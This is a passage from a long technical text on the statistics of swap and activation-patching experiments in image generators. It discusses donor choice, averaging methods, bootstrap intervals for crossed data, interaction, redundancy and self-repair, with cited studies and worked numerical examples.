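Two classes can have very different meanings but nearly identical conditioning vectors. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, studied six models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each model adds the class embedding to the timestep embedding to get a conditioning vector of 1,152 numbers. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of different classes ranged from 0.90 in the original DiT to 0.995 (an angle of about 6 degrees) in REPA, a model trained to match the features of a pretrained image network.

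Much of this similarity comes from the timestep embedding, which is the same for every class at a given step. Suppose two class embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Adding a shared vector of length 10, at right angles to both, raises the similarity to 100/101, or 0.99. When Pham and colleagues left out the timestep embedding, the average similarity fell to between 0.52 and 0.85. So the figure of over 99% describes the combined class and timestep vectors in three of the six models, not the class embeddings alone.

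Pham and colleagues also found that only about 15 to 20 of the 1,152 numbers carried most of the variation between classes. They then set some of the numbers to zero at every denoising step of REPA. They measured quality with FID, where lower is better, and the inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures.

| Numbers set to zero | FID | Inception score |
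|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | 7.21 | 172 |
| 762 smallest (66%) | 9.22 | 125 |
| 2 largest | 7.85 | 164 |
| 8 largest | 524 | 2 |

They conclude that up to two thirds of the numbers can be removed without losing much quality. The evidence is better for removing 39%, since removing 66% lowered the inception score by 29%.

A reader could mistake the damage in the last row for control. An FID of 524 means the pictures were ruined, not that they showed other classes. The eight largest numbers may encode the class, or they may be large for every class and necessary for the network to work at all. A more direct test would replace them with another class's values and check whether the model draws that class.

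When ordinary values are this close together, it also matters whether the experimenter divides by distance. Dividing the change in the picture by the distance between the old and new vectors may seem a fair way to compare parts. Here is an invented example for layout:

| | Latent | Class embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between two ordinary values | 16 | 0.5 |
| Average layout change after a swap | 8 | 1 |
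| Layout change per unit of distance | 0.5 | 2 |

The latent has eight times the effect of the class embedding in natural swaps, but a quarter of its effect per unit of distance. The per-unit score may be useful for studying small errors in a vector, but it doesn't show which part accounts for the differences between ordinary pictures, because class embeddings never differ by a distance of 16.

The per-unit score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply every class embedding by 10 and divide the weights that act on it by 10, the generator draws the same pictures. But the distances between embeddings grow from 0.5 to 5, so the per-unit score falls from 2 to 0.2, below the latent's, while the natural swap score stays at 1.

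### How different should the donor be?

A Labrador and a golden retriever have similar bodies, so swapping their class embeddings could leave the layout unchanged. If the dog moves, the embedding probably affects position. A ship has no legs or head, so swapping in its embedding must change the outline, even if the embedding doesn't separately affect position. The layout score would be high in either case, but the retriever swap gives clearer evidence that the embedding affects position.

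However, a similar donor can't show what the two embeddings have in common. If both dog embeddings tend to produce a close view of an animal on grass, swapping one for the other leaves the view and the grass unchanged, while swapping in the ship embedding might change both.

Swapping in internal components from a distant donor probably also makes unnatural combinations more likely. Besserve and colleagues considered their koala and teddy bear hybrids more challenging than their ostrich and cock hybrids, but they did not measure how damage varies with the distance between classes. An experimenter could measure this by grouping the donors for a Labrador into other dog breeds, other animals and vehicles, and reporting a score for each group.

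Random latents don't need such groups, because they are all about equally far apart. For a latent of 120 independent normal numbers, as in BigGAN, the distance between two draws is about 15.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. To make a closer donor, the experimenter can use

new latent = 0.8 × z + 0.6 × z′

This mixture has the same distribution as an ordinary latent because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The plain average of z and z′ has a typical length of about 7.7 instead of 11, so it is off-distribution.

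### Two studies of image tokens

An image tokenizer compresses a picture into a sequence of tokens, each standing for one entry in a codebook, and a decoder turns the tokens back into a picture. An experimenter can replace any token and decode the result. Two studies did this with different replacement values.

Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, used TiTok, which represents an image with as few as 32 tokens, none of them tied to a fixed area of the image. They took one token position at a time, tried all 4,096 codebook entries there, and kept the one that changed the pixels most. Many of the results were valid images, and the properties that changed mostly matched those they had linked to each position by comparing tokens across groups of photographs.

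This search finds the largest effect a token can have on a picture, which may be far from its usual effect. If 4,095 entries each changed the picture by 1 and the last changed it by 50, the search would return 50, although the average is 1.01. The pixel measure is also biased towards changes in brightness, so a token that affects both lighting and pose might look like a lighting token.

Lao Beyer and colleagues then copied single tokens from a reference picture into the same position in another picture. This transferred background blur, lighting and sharpness, even between unrelated pictures, but transferred pose only sometimes. Copying is better evidence of what a token represents, because the experimenters knew which property the reference picture had and could check whether the other picture acquired it. The failures suggest that pose depends on several tokens together, though the paper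 gives examples and no success rates.

Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş (2026), in *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?*, trained tokenizers with 256 tokens and a codebook of 16,384 entries. One design starts each token from a patch of the picture, and the other uses "registers", which start as learned vectors. Schenkel and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a random codebook entry, mapped the squared change at each pixel and averaged the maps over many pictures. The patch tokens mostly affected small regions. Many register tokens did too, although the design assigned them no place in the picture.

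To measure how widely a token's effect spreads, they calculated the share q of the total change that fell in each patch, and then the entropy:

H = −Σ q ln q

H is 0 if all the change is in one patch, and about 5.5 if it is spread evenly over 256 patches. Because q is a share, H does not depend on the size of the change. Some register tokens had nearly the maximum entropy because they were "dead": replacing them did almost nothing anywhere. High entropy can therefore mean that a token affects the whole picture or hardly affects it, and the total change is needed to tell which.

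| Replacement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Entry causing the largest change | The most a token can change the pixels of a picture | Its usual effect |
| Token from a chosen reference | Whether the token can transfer a known property | How much it contributes to ordinary variation |
| Random entry | Where the pixels change, and by how much | What the token represents |

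A random entry may also be one that never occurs at that position, so some of the change in the image could be damage from an unfamiliar input. Taking the entry from the same position in a random picture would avoid this, although it might still conflict with the other tokens. An average would be riskier still, since the average of several codebook vectors usually isn't in the codebook. Lao Beyer and colleagues got poor results when they adjusted tokens to match a text prompt, unless they kept rounding each vector to a codebook entry.

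The studies seem to disagree, because Lao Beyer and colleagues found tokens for properties of the whole picture, while Schenkel and colleagues found mostly local effects. The different replacements may partly explain this, but the tokenizers also differ in training and number of tokens. Testing all three replacements on one tokenizer would show how much of the difference comes from the replacement.

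### Latents that depend on each other

Some generators sample their latents in order, from coarse to fine. The nested diffusion system of Zhang and colleagues has up to five levels. The top level is a vector of 256 numbers that summarises the whole picture. Each finer level describes smaller regions, and a separate diffusion model samples it given all the coarser levels.

Suppose we replace the top vector of a koala picture with one from a bus picture. We could keep the finer latents at their old values, but then the last stage would receive a summary of a bus along with details of fur and leaves, a combination that probably never occurred in training. Or we could redraw the finer latents given the new summary, to get details that suit a bus. Redrawing includes the top vector's effect through the finer latents, which holding them fixed, a form of clamping, leaves out.

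A small example shows how much the results can differ. Let a be the coarse latent and b = a + e the fine one, where a and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output Y = a + b = 2a + e has variance 5.

| Experiment | Change in Y | Half the average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a, hold b fixed | a′ − a | 1 |
| Replace a, recompute b with the same e | 2(a′ − a) | 4 |
| Replace a, redraw b with a new e | 2(a′ − a) + (e′ − e) | 5 |
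| Keep a, redraw b | e′ − e | 1 |

The coarse latent a appears to account for a fifth, four fifths or all of the variance, depending on what happens to b. Redrawing b with a new e adds variation unrelated to a. Recomputing b with the same e avoids this. The equivalent in a nested diffusion system is to keep each finer level's starting noise and rerun those levels. The noise at each level is independent of the rest, so the squared scores are again shares of the variance, in this example 0.8 for a and 0.2 for e.

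Zhang and colleagues did the experiment in the last row of the table. They kept the latents down to a chosen level and redrew the finer ones. When they kept only the top level, the new pictures were similar in meaning. The more levels they kept, the more the differences were limited to fine detail. The levels don't conflict, because each new latent is drawn to match the ones above it. The pictures differ only in what the coarse latents don't determine.

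*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) describes an earlier version of this test on a variational autoencoder trained on faces. The latents at the lowest resolutions made up less than 1% of the total but almost completely determined the global features of the face. But Child drew the remaining latents with less randomness than usual, which may have made the finer levels seem less influential than they are.

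The result also depends on how much information the designers let the coarse latent carry. Zhang and colleagues took the top vector from a real photograph in a two-level version of their system. The model reproduced the photograph almost exactly, so redrawing the rest changed very little. When they added noise to the vector to limit its information, the model produced new content.

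## How should the effects be averaged?

A swap experiment with 500 pairs gives 500 measured changes, which the experimenter usually combines into a single number. Different ways of combining them can rank the same components differently.

### Signed, absolute and positive-part changes

Suppose we record how many pixels the koala moves to the right after each swap. Opposite movements cancel in a signed average, but not in the absolute average that Besserve et al. used. The positive-part average that Yang et al. used counts every movement to the left as zero but still divides by the total number of pairs.

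| Changes | Signed | Absolute | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise with standard deviation s | 0 | 0.80s | 0.40s |
| 10 pixels right in half the pairs, 10 left in the rest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 pixels right in every pair | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Noise is the difference between unswapped reruns of the same receiver. If it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The positive-part average is always halfway between the signed and absolute averages, so for noise it is about 0.40s. The positive-part average also doesn't distinguish the last two rows.

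Adding more pairs doesn't remove this noise floor, because the experimenter discards the sign of each change before averaging. Averaging 100 signed changes before taking the absolute value lowers the floor to 0.08s, but it also cancels real changes in opposite directions.

Unswapped reruns measure the floor, but subtracting all of it is correct only if the swap has no effect. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, studied the same problem in medical prediction models and called it folding bias, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. In one of their examples, a true error of 0.010 had an average absolute estimate of 0.025, while a true error of 0.045 had one of 0.047. For a true effect δ, the average is

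s√(2/π) × exp(−δ²/2s²) + δ × [2Φ(δ/s) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 2s, this gives 2.02s, so the noise adds almost nothing. Subtracting 0.80s would leave 1.22s, far below the true value. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead solved for the effect that would produce the observed average. The version that removed the most bias shrank all the estimates by one common factor.

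Squared changes are easier to correct for noise. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the effect, the average squared change is δ² + s², so subtracting s² gives δ² for an effect of any size.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the bias gets worse when researchers report only the largest effects. Suppose none of the 448 heads in a DiT has any effect, and an experimenter estimates the signed effect of each one. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will typically be about 3.2 standard errors from zero. Measuring the chosen heads again on new pairs removes this selection bias.

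### Mean or median

Suppose we score each pair from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely replaced picture. Component A scores 0 in 90 of 100 pairs and 1 in the other 10, while component B scores 0.1 in every pair. Both have a mean of 0.1, but the median is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. A therefore looks weak by the mean and seems to have no effect by the median, even though it sometimes replaces the whole picture. Something similar happened with the averaged template tokens in Qwen-Image, where the median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99 and the mean was 0.93.

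A histogram of the changes would show the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping a table with one row per patching experiment and one column per measure, and making many plots from it. They also warn about measures with a threshold, such as the flip rate. If a picture counts as a bus when the classifier's score for "bus" exceeds 0.5, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, but a rise from 0.05 to 0.45 does not.

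The choice of summary can also change which components a study identifies. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched language models for circuits, which are small sets of connections that account for a behaviour. Even when they computed the effects exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its mean. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap with a common reference circuit was 0.571 when they summed the effects over inputs and 0.086 when they took medians, with other settings unchanged. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, so this error rate doesn't show which summary is better.

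When an effect is a ratio, the result depends on whether we divide before or after averaging. Suppose three pairs have swap distances of 2, 3 and 1, and the distances between receiver and donor are 10, 10 and 0.1. Dividing within each pair and then averaging gives 3.5, because the last receiver and donor look almost alike. Dividing the average swap distance by the average distance between receiver and donor gives 0.30. The total-effect index is a ratio of averages, so only the second calculation estimates it, provided the distances are squared first.

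Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in a well-known circuit in GPT-2. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived when they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then computing the percentage. For a few prompts, the score was tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores often come from how researchers define the score, not from defects in the circuit.

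### Pooling over pixels and pictures

Averaging over the whole frame gives every pixel equal weight, so a slight change in a large background can score higher than a new object. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the picture, and a swap replaces it with another that differs in brightness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean absolute change is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If another swap only brightens the background by 0.05, the mean is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Squaring the changes before averaging reverses the order, to 0.009 for the object and about 0.002 for the background, but a background shift of more than 0.1 would still score higher than the object.

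Researchers who evaluate image editing have the same problem, and some score regions separately. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) reports one set of scores for the region that should change and another for the rest. This works only if each score is divided by the size of its own region. The evaluator in *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) measures errors in the background but divides by all the pixels in the frame. If every background pixel has an error of 0.05, the score is 0.04 when the background fills 80% of the picture and 0.01 when it fills 20%.

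*EditAgent* (2026) uses the share of pixels whose colour changes visibly, such as 4.2% of the frame for a small local edit, along with a map of the changes. With a threshold of 0.1, the new object in the example would score 10% and the brighter background 0%. The map is still useful because the threshold hides faint changes that cover the whole picture.

Averaging pictures before comparing them can hide a large effect. Suppose the koala is on the left in half the receivers and on the right in the other half, and every swap moves it to the opposite side. The average picture shows two faint koalas before and after the swaps, so the distance between the average pictures is zero even though every koala moved.

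If the inputs are independent, G(z′, c) has the same distribution as G(z, c), so with enough pairs the average hybrid and the average receiver converge, whatever effect the latent has. FID between the hybrids and the receivers has the same flaw because it compares the two sets of images without pairing each hybrid with its receiver. A swap score therefore has to compare each hybrid with its own receiver before averaging.

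### Pooling over classes and scaling scores

A component may matter only for a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in a classifier for 365 kinds of place. Switching off one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. More than half the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10% for at least one class when switched off.

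The largest drop was also picked from 365 classes, so some of it may be noise, especially as Zhou and colleagues had only 200 test images per class. However, the classes with the largest drops matched what the units respond to, which chance wouldn't explain. A few classes improved slightly, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such improvements in another classifier. Real gains and losses can therefore also cancel in a signed average over classes.

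In diffusion transformers too, the number of blocks that must be changed to remove a concept depends on the concept. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) ranked blocks by how strongly the words for a concept contributed to the image tokens. They then gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, for example with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and checked whether the concept still appeared. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12, so an average over artists would not describe either of them.

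To compare the blocks, Zarei and colleagues counted how often each one ranked in the top 40% for a concept. Every concept adds the same number of blocks to this count, however much those blocks affect the picture. The counts therefore leave out a difference seen in FLUX, where the neutral prompts removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals.

Dividing each concept's scores by its highest score has a similar effect. In this invented example, the unscaled scores are shares of the ceiling:

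| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, unscaled | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Position, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour, unscaled | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Colour, scaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scaling the scores within each concept lets us compare layers, but not concepts. The scaled scores correctly show that layer 1 affects position more than the other layers do. But layer 1's scaled score is twice as high for position as for colour, even though the layer accounts for 4% of the ceiling for position and 30% for colour.

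### How uncertain is the average?

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty. The experimenter draws a new dataset from the existing one with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the average, repeat this thousands of times, and measure how much the averages vary. This works if the observations are independent, but swap pairs that share a receiver or a donor are not.

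Suppose an experimenter swaps the class embeddings of three donors into three koala pictures and gets these layout changes:

| Receiver | Sloth donor | Dog donor | Bus donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Koala B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Koala C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The average is 4. Resampling the nine pairs as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.77. But the experiment used only three donors, and another choice of donors could have given a very different average.

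*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a method that resamples rows and columns separately. For example, we might draw koalas B, B and C, and the sloth, bus and bus donors. A cell's weight is the number of times we drew its row multiplied by the number of times we drew its column, so koala B with the bus counts four times. The average of this resample is 51/9, or 5.67. Over all possible resamples, the standard error is 1.33, much larger than 0.77. Even 1.33 is too low, because three donors are too few to estimate well how much donors vary. The usual formula for the variance of an average, applied to the rows and columns separately, gives a standard error of 1.63.

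In a full table of R receivers and C donors, the true variance of the average is

(receiver variance)/R + (donor variance)/C + (remaining variance)/(RC)

where the remaining variance is specific to each pair. Resampling pairs divides all three variances by RC. With 100 receivers, 100 donors and all three variances equal to 1, the true standard error is 0.142, but resampling pairs gives about 0.017, roughly eight times too small. Resampling rows and columns also gives about 0.142.

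Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. Resampling rows and columns can overestimate the variance, by up to a factor of three if nearly all of it is specific to individual pairs. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends a version of the method to any number of factors, so an experimenter could resample receivers, donors and prompts together. According to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), resampling rows and columns also works in large samples for statistics that vary smoothly with the data, which should include the ratio in the total-effect index. If each receiver and donor appears in only one pair, ordinary resampling of pairs is fine.

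The correction may be modest in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared pairs of research proposals written by language models, with six pairs for each set of background papers. Resampling whole sets instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the ranking of the models. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) similarly resampled whole images, keeping all of each image's repeated runs together.

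The meaning of the interval also depends on what the experimenter resamples. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image editing, resamples the problems within each task but keeps the list of tasks fixed. Its intervals therefore show how much the score would vary with other problems of the same kinds, not with other tasks. Likewise, if the donors in a swap experiment are always a sloth, a dog and a bus, resampling only the koalas gives an interval that applies only to those three donors.

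### Where a token-based generator settles each attribute

*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as a 24×24 grid of 576 tokens, one at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. Huang used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". For each pair, Huang copied the internal states at one layer, over a chosen span of tokens, from one prompt's run (the donor) into the other's (the receiver). The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the receiver's attribute changed to the donor's.

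Huang used CLIP to judge changes in appearance and an object detector to judge the number and position of objects. A change in appearance counted only if the image stayed similar enough to the original, so a plain red image didn't count as a red car.

One summary is the number of tokens, starting from the first, that Huang had to patch before the flip rate reached 50%:

| Attribute | Tokens needed | 95% interval | Pairs |
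|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 48 | 24–352 | 8 |
| Position | 84 | 72–168 | 3 |
| Size | 163 | 128–327 | 12 |
| Colour | 186 | 156–220 | 11 |
| Material | 232 | 184–402 | 9 |

This summary favours early tokens, as Huang acknowledges. Suppose that patching any 100 tokens were enough to change an attribute, regardless of their location. A span growing from the start would reach 50% at token 100, suggesting that the model determines the attribute early, while a span growing backwards from the end would reach 50% at token 477, suggesting the opposite. Sliding a 100-token window along the sequence would give the same flip rate everywhere, correctly showing that location didn't matter. Early patches can still have more influence with this method because they affect all the later tokens, but that difference comes from the model rather than from how the effects are averaged.

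The point estimates are also fragile. The position estimate uses only three pairs, so its flip rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The flip rate for count stays at exactly 50% from token 48 to token 96, so small changes in the sample can move the crossing point a long way. A bootstrap is less reliable for a statistic that jumps like this. In a check on four of the count pairs, the crossing came at token 120 instead of 48. Huang also resampled pairs even though some of them share an object, so the intervals may be too narrow.

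Windows of equal size provide better evidence. Patching tokens 1–144 changed size or colour in 29% of cases, while patching the next 144 changed them in 58%. For count and position, the rate fell from 62% to 52%. These two shifts differ by 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 78, which supports the claim that the best window depends on the attribute. But the results fit poorly with Huang's conclusion that the model fixes count and position within the first quarter of the sequence, since patching the second quarter still changed them about half the time.

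Huang also patched the grid in bands of four rows, with objects placed at the top, centre or bottom of the picture. Patching the first band changed the colour in 5% of pairs. The next three bands changed it in 37%, 32% and 16% of pairs, and the last two never did. When Huang patched all but one band, the flip rate fell by at most 13 percentage points, so no single band was essential.

Controls with 22 to 24 pairs per attribute tested whether any large disturbance would do:

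| Attribute | Right donor, all tokens | Donor differing in another attribute, all tokens | Right donor, early tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 21% | 8% |
| Size | 77% | 45% | 14% |
| Material | 91% | 17% | 0% |

The result for size is the least convincing. A donor that differed in size changed the image's size attribute in 77% of pairs, but a control donor that differed in another attribute still changed it in 45%. Huang attributes the 45% to CLIP's unreliable judgement of "small" and "large".

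The colour window also worked on 38 objects that Huang hadn't used to choose it. Patching 96 tokens there changed the colour in 34.2% of cases. The rate was 26.3% for early tokens, 21.1% for a random window and 0% for late tokens, and only the late window was clearly worse.

In LlamaGen-XL, which uses 256 tokens, position reached 50% after 16 tokens, size after 48, colour after 64, count after 80 and material after 128. Position again came before colour and material, but this time count came after colour. These figures come only from spans that start at the first token, so they have the same bias towards early tokens.

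## What does changing one part at a time miss?

Swapping one component can mislead if that component's effect depends on the value of another component. It can also mislead if two components carry the same information, because replacing either one alone may change nothing. In both cases, swapping the components together gives a result that can't be predicted from the single swaps.

### Interaction

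The earlier example of a generator, Y = 3z + c, has no interaction. Adding a product term creates one:

Y = 3z + c + 2zc = (3 + 2c)z + c

The effect of the latent now depends on the class. Raising z by 1 raises Y by 5 when c = 1, but only by 1 when c = −1. Here are the results for the same receiver (z = 0.5, c = −1) and donor (z′ = −1, c′ = 1) as before:

| Output | Value | Change from receiver |
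|---|---|---|
| Receiver, G(z, c) | −0.5 | |
| Latent swapped, G(z′, c) | −2 | −1.5 |
| Class swapped, G(z, c′) | 3.5 | 4 |
| Both swapped, G(z′, c′) | −4 | −3.5 |

The two single changes add up to 2.5, but swapping both inputs gives −3.5. The difference, −6, is the interaction for this pair.

Suppose again that z and c are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Over many pairs, half the squared score averages 13 for z (9 from the term 3z and 4 from 2zc) and 5 for c (1 from c and 4 from 2zc). These add up to 18, more than the variance of Y, which is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, because both include the 4 from the product term. Dividing each by 14 gives total-effect indices of 0.93 for z and 0.36 for c. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) notes that such indices add up to exactly 1 only if the model is purely additive, and to more than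 1 otherwise.

With two inputs, the excess over the variance of Y equals the interaction variance, 18 − 14 = 4. With three or more inputs it doesn't, because the sum counts a three-way interaction three times. An experimenter can also measure the interaction between two inputs directly from the four pictures:

I = G(z′, c′) − G(z′, c) − G(z, c′) + G(z, c)

The average of I² is four times the interaction variance, which is 16 in this example. The formula works for any pixel or feature and needs no new pictures.

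The single-swap changes have to be subtracted from the double-swap change before squaring. Suppose two swaps each move the koala 5 pixels to the right, and together they move it 10. The swaps don't interact, but the squared distances are 25, 25 and 100, so subtracting after squaring leaves 50 instead of 0. Flip rates can also show an interaction where there is none. If two swaps each raise the classifier's score for "bus" from 0 to 0.3, and together raise it to 0.6, their effects on the score add, but only the double swap flips a label that changes at 0.5.

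Interaction can also account for all of the variation. Let Y = zc, where z and c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the donor has the opposite sign for both inputs, swapping either one flips the output, and swapping both leaves it unchanged. Each input has a total-effect index of 1, but knowing only one doesn't help predict Y.

Greyscale in BigGAN may be a real example of an interaction between the latent and the class embedding. Brock and colleagues describe it as "encoded in the joint z, c space, rather than in z" in the caption to a row of pictures with the same latent but different class embeddings. If the latent alone determined greyscale, the pictures in that row would be all grey or all in colour. But the class embedding alone might still determine it, and ruling that out would take a second row with the same classes and a different latent. The claim also rests on one row,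 so we don't know how common such interactions are.

BigGAN's design makes interactions between the latent and the class embedding likely. Each block adds their contributions to get its gains and biases, but the gains then multiply activations that already depend on the latent through earlier layers. In the formula (3 + 2c)z + c, the gain is 3 + 2c, the activation is z and the bias is c. Diffusion transformers also multiply this way when the class embedding sets the scales in every block.

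Internal components also interact. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) identified 20 units that cause doors to appear, all in the fourth layer of a GAN trained on pictures of churches. They set these units to a fixed high value at one location at a time. On a building, especially where there was already a window, this could produce a door whose size, orientation and material suited the building, but in the sky or on a tree it produced no door. Averaging the effect over all locations would hide this difference.

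### Redundancy

When two heads carry the same information, such as the koala's position in the earlier example, replacing only one changes nothing, but replacing both changes the picture.

Swapping in the other direction reveals the redundancy if only these two heads matter. A hybrid with one head from each run can't match both pictures, so at least one direction must show an effect. With three heads, both directions can show no effect. For example, if later layers follow the majority of the heads, replacing one head changes nothing in either direction.

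Independent inputs can't all hide one another's effects like this, because their total-effect indices add up to at least 1. The risk is much greater for heads and layers, which often carry the same information because they depend on the same latent and class. A sum below 1 is a warning sign that effects are being hidden. For example, if Y is the average of two heads that always have the same value, swapping one head moves Y half as far as swapping both. Each squared score is then a quarter of the ceiling, and the two add up to half of it.

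Attention can create redundancy by itself. A location's attention weights across the tokens must add up to 1, so removing one token increases the weights of the others. Suppose two tokens carry "koala" and each has an attention score of 2, while a third, irrelevant token has a score of 0. The koala tokens together receive 94% of the weight. If we remove one, the other still receives 88%. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) documents compensation between attention scores in several language models. Image generators use the same softmax formula, so this compensation could occur in them too.

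Removing several parts together can have a far larger effect than removing each one alone would suggest. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in ten small transformers trained to sort, removing certain layers one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint drop ranged from 10 to 73 points, so redundancy seems to vary between training runs.

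But a large joint effect doesn't prove that components are redundant, because a bigger disturbance may do disproportionate damage whatever the components contain. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. They replaced each block's output with its average and tested the classifier on 50,000 photographs. Replacing all blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single replacements added together.

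For comparison, they applied disturbances of the same size but with the channels shuffled, so they no longer matched what the blocks had computed. Across whole groups, the damage from shuffled disturbances compounded much less, which suggests that the blocks carried overlapping information. For neighbouring pairs, however, shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the compounding when they kept the alignment between the two blocks. An experimenter who tested pairs without this control could mistake general fragility for redundancy.

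### Self-repair

Sometimes the rest of a network partly cancels the effect of a replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement.

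Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so the remaining drop was less than a third of what the layer had contributed. This backup behavior does not require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and might encourage backups. McGrath and his co-authors found the behavior in a model trained without it.

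*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that some self-repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the activations, and doesn't require a backup. For example, suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. The combined length is 5, so after scaling to length 1 the second component contributes 0.8. If we remove the first component, the second contributes 1, although its own output is the same. Many image generators also normalise their activations, so swapping one part could change how much the others contribute.

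Another explanation is that some later components always cancel part of an earlier one's effect. Suppose an early component adds 10 to a score and a later one always subtracts 40% of that, leaving 6. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later component follows the same rule throughout, even though it seems to have compensated for the loss.

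*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this explanation in four language models that judged statements as true or false, by changing the early component in steps instead of removing it at once. If a backup switched on when the signal was lost, its response should stay flat and then rise, but the responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 later components, 52 reliably opposed the early one and 16 reinforced it. When the response is linear, there is no hidden interaction, and the fall of 6 in the example is the correct total effect.

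No one appears to have repeated the Hydra measurement in an image generator. The closest test is in *Dominant vs. Dominated* (Jeong and Lee, 2025), which studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. Given "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for example, Stable Diffusion usually draws the castle and leaves out the coaster. Jeong and Lee suppressed one attention head at a time and counted a prompt as solved if this reduced the problem for any head. They did the same for prompts that make the model reproduce a training image.

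| Problem | Model | Prompts solved by suppressing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced training image | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| One concept crowds out another | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| One concept crowds out another | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Jeong and Lee then suppressed random sets of two or three heads in the same layer. This solved more cases of reproduced images. For the crowded-out concepts, it mostly damaged the pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed little in 2.1. They conclude that many heads help one concept dominate.

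This is consistent with redundancy but doesn't demonstrate self-repair, because they didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their contributions. Their sets also came from a single layer, so they couldn't detect a backup in another layer. Their method also doesn't fully switch a head off. It multiplies the attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which gives all tokens nearly equal weight, so the head still passes on the average of the prompt's value vectors, including the one for "castle".

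Results from GANs can be ambiguous too. In a GAN trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in a layer, choosing a different set for each kind of object. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made the tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Other units may also have been able to draw the furniture, though Bau and colleagues suggest instead that the GAN had learned that conference rooms always contain chairs.

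### Total and direct effects

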